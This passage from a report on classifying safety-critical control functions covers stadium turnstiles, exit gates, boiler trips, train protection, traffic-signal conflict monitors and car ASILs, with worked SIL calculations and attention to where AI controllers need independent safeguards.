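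Giving exit directions is safety-critical because neither of the safeguards that might stop the injury passes step 6. Stewards could wave people away from the wrong exit, but they may be following the same screens. The spoken message might contradict the arrow, but the crowd would then have to choose which to follow.

Queue times share a command path with the evacuation directions on the screens, so the scheduling software that updates the food-stall queues is on a safety-critical path too. The owners could keep it there and protect it accordingly. It would probably be cheaper to install a relay that disconnects the screens from the scheduling software and blanks them when the fire alarm sounds, so that people follow the fixed exit signs. Queue times could then stay informational, because the screens would never direct an evacuation.

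### Turnstiles at full time

Fans pass through the turnstiles when they enter and leave a sports ground. The UK's Sports Grounds Safety Authority (SGSA) describes entry and exit as periods of particular vulnerability, because large numbers of people move through restricted spaces.

Suppose the turnstiles stay on "entry" at full time. The first people to reach them cannot get through, and the people behind them block their way back. According to the inventory, the turnstiles turn freely outwards when the power fails, but here the power is on and the setting is wrong. Stewards could open side gates, but these count as a protection only if they are wide enough, have somebody standing beside them and do not use the same local controller as the turnstiles. A realistic test would need a full crowd, which would be dangerous. Because some doubt will therefore remain, the turnstiles go up to safety-critical.

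US building codes also restrict the use of turnstiles as exits. According to Boon Edam's *Red Alert! Security Entrances and Emergency Egress Plans*, a low tripod turnstile can count as an exit for at most 50 people and can never be the only way out. Boon Edam sells security entrances, so it has little reason to exaggerate this restriction.

The owners could fit turnstiles that always turn outwards, whatever the software commands, so that a wrong setting would no longer trap people who are leaving. It could still stop people from coming in before kick-off, when a crowd may build up against a wall or a road outside. That failure needs a different protection, such as stewards who hold the queue further back. The control moves down to operational only when there is proven protection against both failures.

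### The substation door

US rules require the substation door both to keep people out and to let a trapped worker leave. Unattended entrances to areas with live equipment must stay locked against unqualified people, according to Electrical Contractor. Under the workplace rule summarised in J. J. Keller's *Exit strategy*, an exit door must not have any alarm or device that would restrict emergency use of the exit if the alarm or device failed. The regulator also objects to a "Push to Exit" button that people must press before the panic bar works, because somebody in a smoke-filled room may not find it.

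The procedure grades the two sides of the door separately because they can have different hardware. On the corridor side, the worst failure is a lock that opens when it should not. This might expose only one person, but that person could touch a live conductor and die before anyone could intervene. Keeping people out is therefore safety-critical.

iDigHardware (2013) quotes the US electrical code's requirement that vault doors swing outwards and have, on the inside, panic bars, pressure plates or similar devices that "open under simple pressure". If the device is purely mechanical, the inside of the door has no electronic function to assign to a tier.

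If the worker is unconscious, a rescuer has to get in from the corridor, and the worker could die if the lock doesn't accept the rescuer's card. A physical key is an independent protection if someone on duty has it. But unlocking the door remotely as soon as an alarm sounds could lead the rescuer to touch the same live equipment, so somebody has to confirm first that the power is off. The corridor side therefore has no single state, locked or unlocked, that is safe in every emergency.

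### When the danger changes by the minute

A stadium turnstile set the wrong way is a nuisance on a weekday morning with twenty visitors on a tour, but it could kill people at full time, when the crowd is leaving. Giving it the same tier at both times looks crude, so there is a case for letting the tier change with conditions. The SGSA advises grounds to adapt their entry and exit plans to the current threat level.

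Classifying a control by its worst use has drawbacks. If staff need a second person's approval to reverse a turnstile for a school party, they will soon find a way to avoid asking, and they may keep the habit on match day. The method also depends on the team anticipating how the venue will be used. A team that considered only football might miss a concert, where the crowd stands on the pitch and leaves by different stairs.

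Switching tiers by mode fails more dangerously, because whatever sets the mode becomes a safety-critical control. If the match timetable sets it, the crowd from an abandoned match will leave while the turnstiles are still in their relaxed mode. If an AI system's crowd count sets it, one error can both miss the crowd and give the AI permission to steer it. The changeover also has to cancel any permissions that programs already hold and any queued commands.

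*Infrastructure-Aware Runtime Protection of Co-Deployed AI Services at the Industrial Edge* (Sathyavageeswaran, Nath and colleagues, 2026) proposes what looks like mode switching for factories where several AI services share one computer. The system keeps recalculating a criticality score for each service from six measures, including the physical consequence of a bad output, the age of the input data and how directly the service drives an actuator. The weights change with the type of problem, so the age of the data counts for more when the network slows down.

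The scheme has not yet been tested on hardware under such stress. It also relies on each service to report its own score accurately, which would be a poor basis for deciding who may open a gate. It is weaker support for mode switching than it seems, because each service gets its class (safety-critical, supervisory or analytical) when it registers, and the changing score mainly determines which service to protect first.

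The IAEA combines the two approaches differently. It identifies functions separately for each plant state, such as normal operation or an accident, but puts a function that fits more than one category in the highest. A stadium can do the same by analysing match days, tours and concerts separately, then giving each control the highest tier it receives in any of them.

Classifying each control by its worst use is the better default, and modes can still change what people and programs may do with it. On a tour day, for example, a staff member could check that the concourse is empty and turn a key that lets the reception desk operate one turnstile, which would remain classified as safety-critical. The permission should end when a timer runs out or the connection fails, and anyone should be able to cancel it without approval.

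### Signs of a wrong tier

A control rated safety-critical is probably in too high a tier if nobody can describe the injury it would cause. Shared override passwords and two-second approvals also suggest that the tier is too high, because staff may no longer believe the label. The IAEA warns of "over-categorization". To avoid it, the agency assumes that all other independent functions work correctly when it assesses the ordinary upsets expected during a plant's life. If a stadium team ignored the protection provided by a tested thermal cut-out, it would put every thermostat in the same tier as the exit gates, and the gates would get less attention.

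Reviewers can find controls in too low a tier more easily by reading the written reasons than by looking at the tiers. "It is only a screen" describes the device and "it has never happened" is about likelihood, so neither addresses what a failure could cause. "An operator checks it" may be a good reason, but only if the record shows how long the check takes and what the operator would see that the program did not. A control with a history of minor injuries clearly does not belong in the informational tier.

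Labels from other schemes can also mislead. Stanford University puts AI systems that can only read data in its low-risk tier, which makes sense for a scheme concerned largely with sensitive data. A crowd-density counter also only reads data, but an error in its count could cause operators to miss a crush. Advisory outputs also differ in how much they influence decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish general information that supports a person's assessment from a specific recommendation, which they treat as playing a decisive role. For example, "stair 4 is 90% full" is general information, while "close stair 4" is a recommendation. A busy operator is more likely to follow the recommendation without checking, so a team should be slower to count that operator as a protection.

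The EU's legal categories do not match the tiers either. In its examples for *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission treats an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but not an analytics platform that changes nothing directly. It also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, because it finds no direct link between the system and the harm, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. Under the three-tier procedure, an assessor would then have to identify what prevents a malfunction from leading to that harm. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that the EU rules apply only where the organisation using the system is a designated "critical entity", so the same AI system could be classified as high-risk at one site and not at another, even though the gate it operates would be equally dangerous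 at both.

### When to classify again

IAEA recommends reviewing classifications throughout a plant's life and keeping the reasons in a record that an auditor can check. For the stadium and station, these changes should prompt a review:

- Somebody or something new can command the function, including an AI system that gains permission to write where it could previously only read.
- Two functions start to share a controller, network or login.
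- A protection disappears, fails a test or starts to depend on the control it protects against. Cutting the number of stewards counts, even though no equipment changes.
- The site finds a new use for the function, such as showing evacuation routes on advertising screens.
- The crowd changes in size, direction or behaviour, for instance because of a new stand or a closed station entrance.
- A contractor replaces a lock, sensor or control program, even with a supposedly identical one.
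- An incident, near miss or drill turns out differently from what the record predicts.

The review may leave the tier unchanged. Even a better AI model is a reason for a review, because operators who come to trust it may stop checking its advice, which weakens a protection. Khlaaf's argument for assessing each intended use separately also applies here. A driving system that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. If the railway wants to use the stadium's crowd-counting system on its platforms, where people stand beside moving trains, it should start again at step 1.

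## How industrial safety standards grade control functions

Sorting the stadium's controls into tiers shows which ones can injure people, but not how reliable their protections need to be. For example, the lounge heater's cut-out would justify the same tier whether it failed one time in twenty or one time in a thousand. Industrial safety standards grade a protective function according to how much protection the hazard needs.

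### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Before the 1980s, safety systems used relays, electrical switches whose behaviour engineers could check by tracing the wiring. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that software was harder to inspect and easier to change, and that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508, a general standard for using electronics and software in safety systems. Process plants, machinery, nuclear power and railways now have their own related standards.

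IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power when the motor gets too hot provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

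The guide then shows how one hazard, a potential source of harm, leads to a grade. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which people lift to clean the blade. The hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do. When the cover rises 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment determines how reliably the function must work, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. In this example, the function needs safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Both requirements matter, because someone could still lose a hand if the brake never failed but took three seconds to stop the blade.

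The SIL depends on the required risk reduction, which is the gap between the existing risk and the risk people will tolerate. IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 80, or 0.0125, cuts this to about one death every 800 years, a risk reduction factor of 80. Authorities, companies or society have to decide whether that rate is acceptable, because no calculation can show it. Lundteigen notes that any threshold implies accepting some deaths, however rare.

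| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

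The PFD column applies to functions that the site needs less than once a year on average, such as releasing the exit gates in a fire. The hourly column applies to functions needed more often or all the time, such as a lift's door interlock. The interlock has to keep the doors shut whenever the lift is elsewhere, so its failures per hour matter more than its chance of failing on a single occasion.

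Few process plants use SIL 4 because the low failure rates it requires are hard to achieve and maintain, although railway signalling relies on it. IEC 61508 does not apply to a system whose safety functions all need less than SIL 1.

### Random and systematic failures

A relay contact that wears out fails at random. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but records from thousands of them give a usable average failure rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, software, instructions or maintenance. Under the definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can eliminate a systematic failure.

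Duplicating equipment helps against wear but not against a mistake that both copies share. If the programmer of the exit-gate controller confuses north with south, the controller and a spare running the same program will both open the wrong gates in every fire.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. According to the IEC, the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. About two-thirds of the failures therefore originated before the system was in use. Changes after commissioning caused another 20%. The sample is small, but the last figure suggests that frequent updates from an AI supplier are a risk.

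A PFD calculated from component failure rates leaves out most of this, so a SIL also sets requirements for the work, including how engineers structure the hardware, write and test the software, and document changes. These requirements get stricter as the level rises, and a manufacturer has to meet them as well as the PFD target to reach SIL 3.

Machine-learning errors are largely systematic too. If a crowd-counting model was trained without images of people in plastic rain ponchos, it may miscount them at every rainy match, on every computer that runs it. Khlaaf therefore recommends methods that examine the whole system and the harm it could do even when every part works as designed.

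### The everyday controller and the safety system

Chemical plants and refineries use IEC 61511, which applies the ideas of IEC 61508 to their industry. It calls the everyday controller the basic process control system and the independent safety system the safety instrumented system. The hypothetical stadium could have a small version of each in its boiler house. A controller adjusts the gas burner to keep the boiler's pressure steady. A separate device, called a trip, shuts off the gas if the pressure rises too far.

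These two systems are among several protection layers, which engineers often draw as the rings of an onion around the process. Control and monitoring are innermost. The next layers prevent accidents and include operators' responses to alarms, mechanical relief valves and safety trips. Measures that limit the damage are further out, followed by the emergency services. Each layer reduces the risk by its own factor only if it works independently of the others.

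IEC (2003), the first edition of the process standard, requires the everyday control system to be independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the owner also builds the everyday system to safety standards. The two systems may exchange operating data, but neither a failure in an ordinary function nor programming access to that function should be able to cause a dangerous failure in a safety function. Under that rule, an AI system could have a login to the boiler's burner controller only if the same login could not affect the safety trip.

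The standard also bars a team from assuming that the everyday controller has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure every 11 years. If the controller also serves as a protection layer, the risk reduction factor claimed for it must be below 10 under the first edition and no more than 10 under the 2016 edition.

Many engineers find the first of these limits absurd. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long served on a committee that works on the standard, concedes on the Kenexis podcast that they have a point. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops would expect about ten dangerous failures a year, and most plants seem to have far fewer. He defends the limit anyway because 10⁻⁵ an hour is the boundary of SIL 1, so a team that assumes a lower rate is claiming to have a safety-grade controller without having done the work to build one.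 Staff can also alter ordinary control loops, or switch them to manual, without a formal review. His defence looks stronger for an AI controller, which may behave differently after every update and has no long failure record to support a lower rate.

The 2016 edition also restricts double counting, as Kenexis explains in another episode. The team can count at most one protection that runs through the control system if a fault in that system starts the accident, and two if something else does, such as a failed pump. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the two protections may share a central processor but need separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices. A backup controller on standby does not count as independent, because it takes over only when something detects the first controller's fault. A second copy of an AI model is not independent either, since it would probably misread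 the same input in the same way.

Alarms reduce risk only if somebody acts on them. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a failure rate of 1 in 100 may be achievable. But if a company claims a rate better than 1 in 10, the alarm and the operator together become a safety-related system that needs its own SIL, and the alarm must be independent of the process controls.

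Confusion between the two kinds of system contributed to a disaster at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. In its map of the causes, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, includes safety-relevant alarms on operational control systems. It also notes that the company responsible for installation and maintenance did not understand that the design was unsuitable as independent protection against overfilling. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, report that a task group then proposed using layer-of-protection analysis to determine how reliable such protection must be.

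### A worked calculation

Layer-of-protection analysis starts with how often something goes wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent protection fails. It can also include conditions that affect the harm, such as whether anyone is nearby. The figures below are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one.

Suppose a fault in the burner control lets the stadium boiler's pressure rise dangerously 0.1 times a year. The operator is supposed to shut off the gas when an alarm sounds, but this fails 1 time in 10. People are in the boiler house 20% of the time. The owners will tolerate one fatal accident in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. They need to work out how reliable the separate trip must be to meet that limit.

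| | Alarm separate from the AI system | One AI system runs the burner control and the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Control faults per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Chance that people are present | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fatal accidents per year without the trip | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Tolerable fatal accidents per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Highest acceptable PFD for the trip | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
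| Required level | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

In the first column, multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.002 accidents a year. Dividing the tolerable rate of 0.00001 by 0.002 gives 0.005, so the trip may fail no more than once in 200 demands.

In the second column, the alarm gets no separate credit because the fault that causes the accident can also stop the alarm from sounding. If the AI system reads a pressure of 9 bar as 6 bar, it will leave the burner on and the alarm off. The trip may now fail only once in 2,000 demands, so it must be ten times as reliable as before, even though the trip itself is unchanged and the boiler is no hotter.

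That change could be expensive. Under the default rules in the 2003 edition, the sensors and valves in a SIL 2 function must keep working despite one fault, and those in a SIL 3 function despite two. The boiler might therefore need a third pressure sensor and a third gas valve. Giving the alarm its own sensor and wiring, which the AI system cannot access, would usually be simpler. A mechanical relief valve would also help. If the valve failed independently 1 time in 10, the trip's requirement would return to 0.005 even with the AI system running both the control and the alarm.

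The 20% figure is probably the weakest in the calculation. Faults may be more likely while a technician is working on the boiler, and an alarm may bring an operator into the boiler house while the pressure is rising. If somebody is always there when the pressure rises, the requirement in the first column tightens to 0.001. That is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, where Lundteigen chooses the stricter level.

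The rate of control faults is also uncertain once AI is involved. Under the standard, a team cannot assume a rate below about 0.1 a year, but the true rate may be higher. With a dangerous error every two years, the required PFD in the second column would be 0.0001, on the border of SIL 4.

The calculation also assumes that faults are accidental. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant on industrial risk, warns that an attacker could manipulate an AI system into making small adjustments that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. Koelemij would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but keep independent protection layers outside its authority. The boiler example supports this separation even without an attacker, because combining the controller with just one of its protections raised the required SIL.

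### Machinery, nuclear and security grades

Machine builders can choose between two standards. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), while the older ISO 13849 uses five performance levels, from a to e, with e the strictest. These levels grade the safety functions of a machine's control system, such as the interlock on a blade's cover. The designer chooses the required level by answering the same questions as in a risk graph, then has to show that the circuit reaches it, based on the circuit's structure, the reliability of its parts and how well it detects its own faults.

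Performance levels correspond to hourly rates of dangerous failure, so they map fairly closely to SILs. Levels b and c fall in the SIL 1 band, d in SIL 2 and e in SIL 3, while a is below SIL 1. The risk graph for SILs in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* also includes the probability that the dangerous event will occur. Some of its branches end outside the four SILs because the function has no special safety requirements or because a single electronic system would not be enough.

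Nuclear standards give less weight to a calculated failure rate. IEC 61226 puts a function in category A if it has a principal role in achieving or maintaining safety, in B if its role is complementary, and in C if its role is auxiliary or indirect. The British regulator's categories follow the same pattern. The category depends mainly on what would happen without the function and how soon the plant would need it. It determines how strictly engineers must design the equipment, but it does not correspond to any particular probability of failure on demand.

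Neither a category nor a PFD describes well how a person takes over from AI in a reactor's controls. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that AI should share control of a hazardous process only if control can pass between the AI and a human, in either direction, with acceptable risk. They cite a 2010 incident at the US plant Arkansas Nuclear One, which involved no AI, where an incomplete switch from automatic to manual operation of a control rod led to excessive power within about 40 seconds.

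Consultants at the engineering firm Mott MacDonald wrote the paper, so it does not represent a regulator's position. It assumes that AI is suitable in principle but rules out fully autonomous operation. According to the paper, British law requires an operator to show that it has reduced risk to as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Operators normally have to meet numerical risk targets as well.

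Security levels in the IEC 62443 standards for industrial cybersecurity are easy to confuse with SILs because both run from 1 to 4. Each zone, a group of equipment with similar security needs, gets a level based on the kind of misuse or attack it must resist. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 protects against sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against similar attackers with much greater resources and motivation.

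A stadium gate release could meet SIL 3 even if many people knew its password. When IEC published its basic guide in 2004, IEC 61508 did not cover precautions against unauthorised people. According to Kenexis, the process standard has required a security risk assessment of the safety system only since its 2016 edition.

### The grades beside the three tiers

The table shows roughly where each scheme's grades fall. It is not a conversion chart, because the schemes grade different things.

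| Scheme | What receives the grade | Informational tier | Operational tier | Safety-critical tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL (IEC 61508, IEC 61511) | A safety function | None | None for the control, though the function that protects against its errors may have one | SIL 1 to 4, where an electronic safety function prevents the harm |
| Performance level (ISO 13849) | A safety function in a machine's control system | None | None for the control, though its guard may have one | a to e |
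| Nuclear category (IEC 61226) | A function important to nuclear safety | Usually none | C or none | A or B, sometimes C |
| Security level (IEC 62443) | A zone of equipment | Any | Any | Any, but usually a high one |

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, and the most common mistake is to give one to a device or a whole site. Manufacturers sell parts with SIL certificates, but a certificate only shows that the part is suitable for a function of that level. Suppose the stadium buys a smoke detector, a controller and a gate lock, each with a PFD of 0.005 and a SIL 2 certificate. If the gates open only when all three work, the function's PFD is about 0.015, which is SIL 1. HSE likewise warns that a quoted SIL for a component doesn't remove the need to check the complete function. The stadium as a whole can't have a single SIL because it has many safety functions with different requirements.

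A function's tier depends on whether an independent protection would prevent the injury, while its SIL depends on how much risk remains after counting that protection. If the boiler has a relief valve, a team using the tier test might call the trip operational because the valve backs it up, then call the valve operational because the trip backs it up. To close this loophole, a team should put any function that needs a SIL in the safety-critical tier, whatever other protections exist.

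Some safety-critical controls have no SIL. For example, a failure rate for electronic parts doesn't cover an evacuation announcer saying the wrong thing. Software that only gives information can still need a SIL. The IEC's examples of safety-related systems include decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, so the stadium's crowd-density display could qualify if stewards relied on it instead of watching the stairs.

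Finally, a PFD measures only failures to act. This works reasonably well for a boiler, because shutting off the gas is nearly always safe. The exit gates can endanger people whether they are open or shut, so they need two safety functions with separate SILs, one to open the gates in a fire and one to hold people back from a full platform. Improving one can weaken the other. If the owners add a second smoke detector that can open the gates by itself, the gates are less likely to stay shut in a fire but more likely to open when the platform is full.

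## How transport safety standards grade control functions

Vehicles differ in whether they have a reliable safe state. A train can usually stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying. Transport standards grade control functions by the harm they can do, but they differ on how much they count a driver's or pilot's reaction as protection.

### Rail: tolerable hazard rates

The tolerable hazard rate is how often, per hour of operation, a function may create a hazard, such as a clear signal into a section of track that another train occupies. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) lists the rates for each SIL, which match the hourly bands in IEC 61508. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ times an hour.

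Train doors illustrate how a railway might derive such a rate. Suppose it will tolerate one death per train in 100,000 years from doors that open while the train is moving. If one in 20 of these openings would kill somebody, the railway can tolerate one opening per train every 5,000 years, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which falls in SIL 3. If every opening would kill somebody, the tolerable rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ an hour and the function would need SIL 4. Even at the SIL 3 rate, a fleet of 50 trains would have one of these openings about once a century.

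The driverless Copenhagen Metro uses both levels. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, citing Wigger's *Experience with safety integrity level (SIL) allocation in railway applications* (2001), list its interlocking and speed profile control as SIL 4 and its door management as SIL 3. The difference is probably due to the number of people at risk, because an interlocking fault can send two full trains towards each other, while a door fault mainly endangers people beside the door.

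Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, describe SIL 4 as one failure every 100,000 years. That is the strict end of the band, and the lenient end is one failure about every 11,400 years. They contrast these rates with the typical target for AI models, which is 80–99% accuracy. Accuracy measures errors per decision rather than failures over time, but a model that checks the track once a second with 99% accuracy makes about 36 errors an hour. For that model to meet even the lenient end of SIL 4, no more than one in 3.6 billion of those errors could be dangerous.

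### How train protection catches a driving error

Railways can automate driving without holding the driving software to that standard, because a separate system can stop the train. Automatic train operation controls the power and brakes, while automatic train protection checks that the train stays within its permitted speed and distance. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), the protection unit can apply the brakes but not the power (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026, *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System*).

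Suppose an automatically driven train approaches the stadium's station after a match, while another train is still at the platform.

1. The interlocking keeps the occupied platform out of the approaching train's route. The train receives a movement authority, which is permission to go as far as a stated point, in this case just short of the platform.
2. The protection unit calculates a braking curve, the highest speed at each position from which the train can still stop in time. At 72 km/h, with steady braking of 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 250 metres to stop. It needs another 40 metres if the brakes take two seconds to respond.
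3. The automatic driver chooses a speed. In the European system, three modules recommend speeds based on the timetable, the supervised speed limit and the next stopping point, and the train follows the lowest.
4. A fault makes the automatic driver hold 72 km/h when it should be slowing down.
5. The protection unit keeps comparing the train's measured speed with the curve. With 290 metres left, it applies the emergency brake, whatever the automatic driver commands.
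6. The train stops before the end of its authority. Passengers are late and a few may have stumbled, but the trains do not collide.

*Formal Methods in Railways* (2021) describes the same arrangement in metros. The automatic driver can have a lower grade because the protection unit applies the brakes if the train goes too fast. Under the three tiers, the automatic driver's speed command is operational and the protection unit is safety-critical. This classification holds only if the protection unit doesn't rely on the automatic driver for its measurements. An ETCS unit works out its own position from the wheels' rotation and corrects it when it passes transponders on the track. If it doesn't detect an expected transponder, it normally stops the train.

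Train protection covers speed and distance, and other hazards need their own safeguards. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the industry's grades of automation (GoA) to show who handles each task as automation increases.

| Task | GoA 1 | GoA 2 | GoA 3 | GoA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep routes safe and trains apart | System | System | System | System |
| Prevent excessive speed | System | System | System | System |
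| Drive the train | Human | System | System | System |
| Watch the track for people and obstacles | Human | Human | System | System |
| Manage doors and boarding | Human | Human | Human | System |
| Handle emergencies and faults | Human | Human | Human | System |

At GoA 2, an automatic system takes over driving, but a person still watches the track. GoA 3 removes that safeguard. If somebody falls from the platform, the signalling still shows the line as clear, so the protection unit does not brake. The obstacle detector therefore needs a high safety grade of its own.

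The exit gates create a similar problem. Under ETCS, the control centre can extend a train's movement authority but cannot revoke it. It can only shorten the authority, if the train accepts the change, or send an emergency stop. Neither helps if the gates release a crowd onto the platform when an arriving train is 200 metres away at 72 km/h, because the train cannot stop in time. The signaller therefore needs a warning, if possible before the gates open, and trains may have to approach slowly whenever a crowd is waiting behind the gates.

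Stopping a train creates its own risks. Darowski and colleagues mention a 2023 attack in which someone halted Polish trains by broadcasting a stop command over the radio. A stopped train is unlikely to hit anything, but passengers stuck between stations on a hot evening may try to climb out onto the track.

### Road signals and conflict monitors

The traffic lights outside the stadium have a similar division of work. A controller program sets which lights turn green and for how long. In US signal cabinets, a separate device called a conflict monitor measures the voltage on the lamp circuits, so it detects what the lamps show regardless of the program's commands.

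A technician sets which greens the monitor allows together, often by fitting wire links to a circuit card. If a software fault gives green to both the cars leaving the stadium and the traffic crossing their path, the monitor trips a relay in less than a second. The relay disconnects the lamps from the controller and connects them to a simple flasher. Drivers then see flashing red, which they must treat as a stop sign, although the main road may get flashing yellow instead. After a conflict, the lights generally keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor.

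The monitor is there to prevent conflicting greens and does not check whether the signal timing is sensible. It permits a green too short for an elderly pedestrian to cross six lanes, a plan that holds pedestrians at the kerb for so long that they walk out into traffic, or one that backs a queue up over a railway crossing. Some newer monitors also check that each yellow lasts long enough, but this addresses only part of the problem. If the technician enters the wrong list of conflicting signals, the monitor may permit conflicting greens too.

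An AI system that adjusts the timings after a match could therefore injure people without tripping the monitor. Minimum crossing times would help if stored in the controller, where the AI system could not change them. If the monitor and the minimum times were both in place and tested, and something kept queues off the railway crossing, the remaining choice of timings might be classed as operational.

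Flashing red is also a less complete safe state than a stopped train, because drivers still have to work out for themselves who goes first. They can probably manage this at 3 a.m., but they may not when thousands of people are leaving a match, so the police or stewards would need to take over the junction quickly.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers build the driver's reaction into the grade itself. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. A hazard below A gets the label QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary development practice is enough. The grade depends on three scores:

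- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to be fatal.
- Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

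The standard sets out the results in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Any lower total is QM, as is any hazard that scores zero on any of the three.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assessed an automated driving system, uses a lane-keeping system as an example. Suppose a fault turns the steering wheel with extreme force on a motorway. Leaving the lane at that speed can kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and drivers cannot hold the wheel even with both hands (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the car needs ASIL D protection. A simple limit on the steering force is enough, and it needs no camera or AI to locate the lane.

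With the limit in place, the system can still drift gently out of its lane, but most drivers would correct that (C1). Werling and colleagues say such a fault is usually rated QM. Lowering only the controllability score would give a total of 8, or ASIL B, so a QM rating also requires lower scores for severity or exposure. The manufacturer can then set a target for the drift, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and test it on the road.

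This division of work between the limiter and the driver fails once the driver stops watching. BMW's system, which is Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation, lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Drivers may need several seconds to understand what is happening and take over, which is too slow if a pedestrian steps out, so the sensors and software have to provide the protection that the driver used to.

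Werling and colleagues give a simplified example of how redundancy can help. A camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if any two detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The estimated miss rates are set higher than the observed ones, at roughly 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, because a sensor that has not failed in 1,000 trials may still fail later. If the sensors fail independently, at least two will miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Showing the same rate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

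Most of that gain depends on the sensors failing independently. If one encounter in 10,000 happened in weather that blinded two of the sensors, the car would fail about ten times as often as estimated. Adding a third sensor vulnerable to the same weather would not help much.

#### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 26262 deals with faults, and its method is to fix every one that engineers find. A camera system that usually recognises pedestrians but occasionally misses one may have no fault to fix. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance shortcomings. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI, with more attention to training data and development tools.

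*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional parts, such as a program that filters sensor readings before they reach the model. Engineers assign safety requirements to the AI system as they would to any other part. If it can't meet them, perhaps because suitable training data is scarce, they have to change the design of the wider system or restrict where it operates. Once the system is in service, they also have to keep checking that the conditions assumed in training still apply.

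Skoglund and colleagues use the case of an AI model that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the model reads 70% when the battery is nearly full, the car may overcharge it, and the battery may overheat and release gas into the cabin. A simple monitor checks the voltage and temperature and can block the model's estimate before the battery reaches thermal runaway, which is self-sustaining overheating. Engineers can assign the strict safety requirement to the monitor because they can analyse it completely. However, the monitor catches only some of the model's failures, and Skoglund and colleagues point out that the model keeps a share of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure.

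ISO/PAS 8800 also does not settle how good the model has to be. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already turned a risk target for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. They say the existing standards do not explain how to do that for Level 3 and above.

### Aviation: failure conditions and software levels

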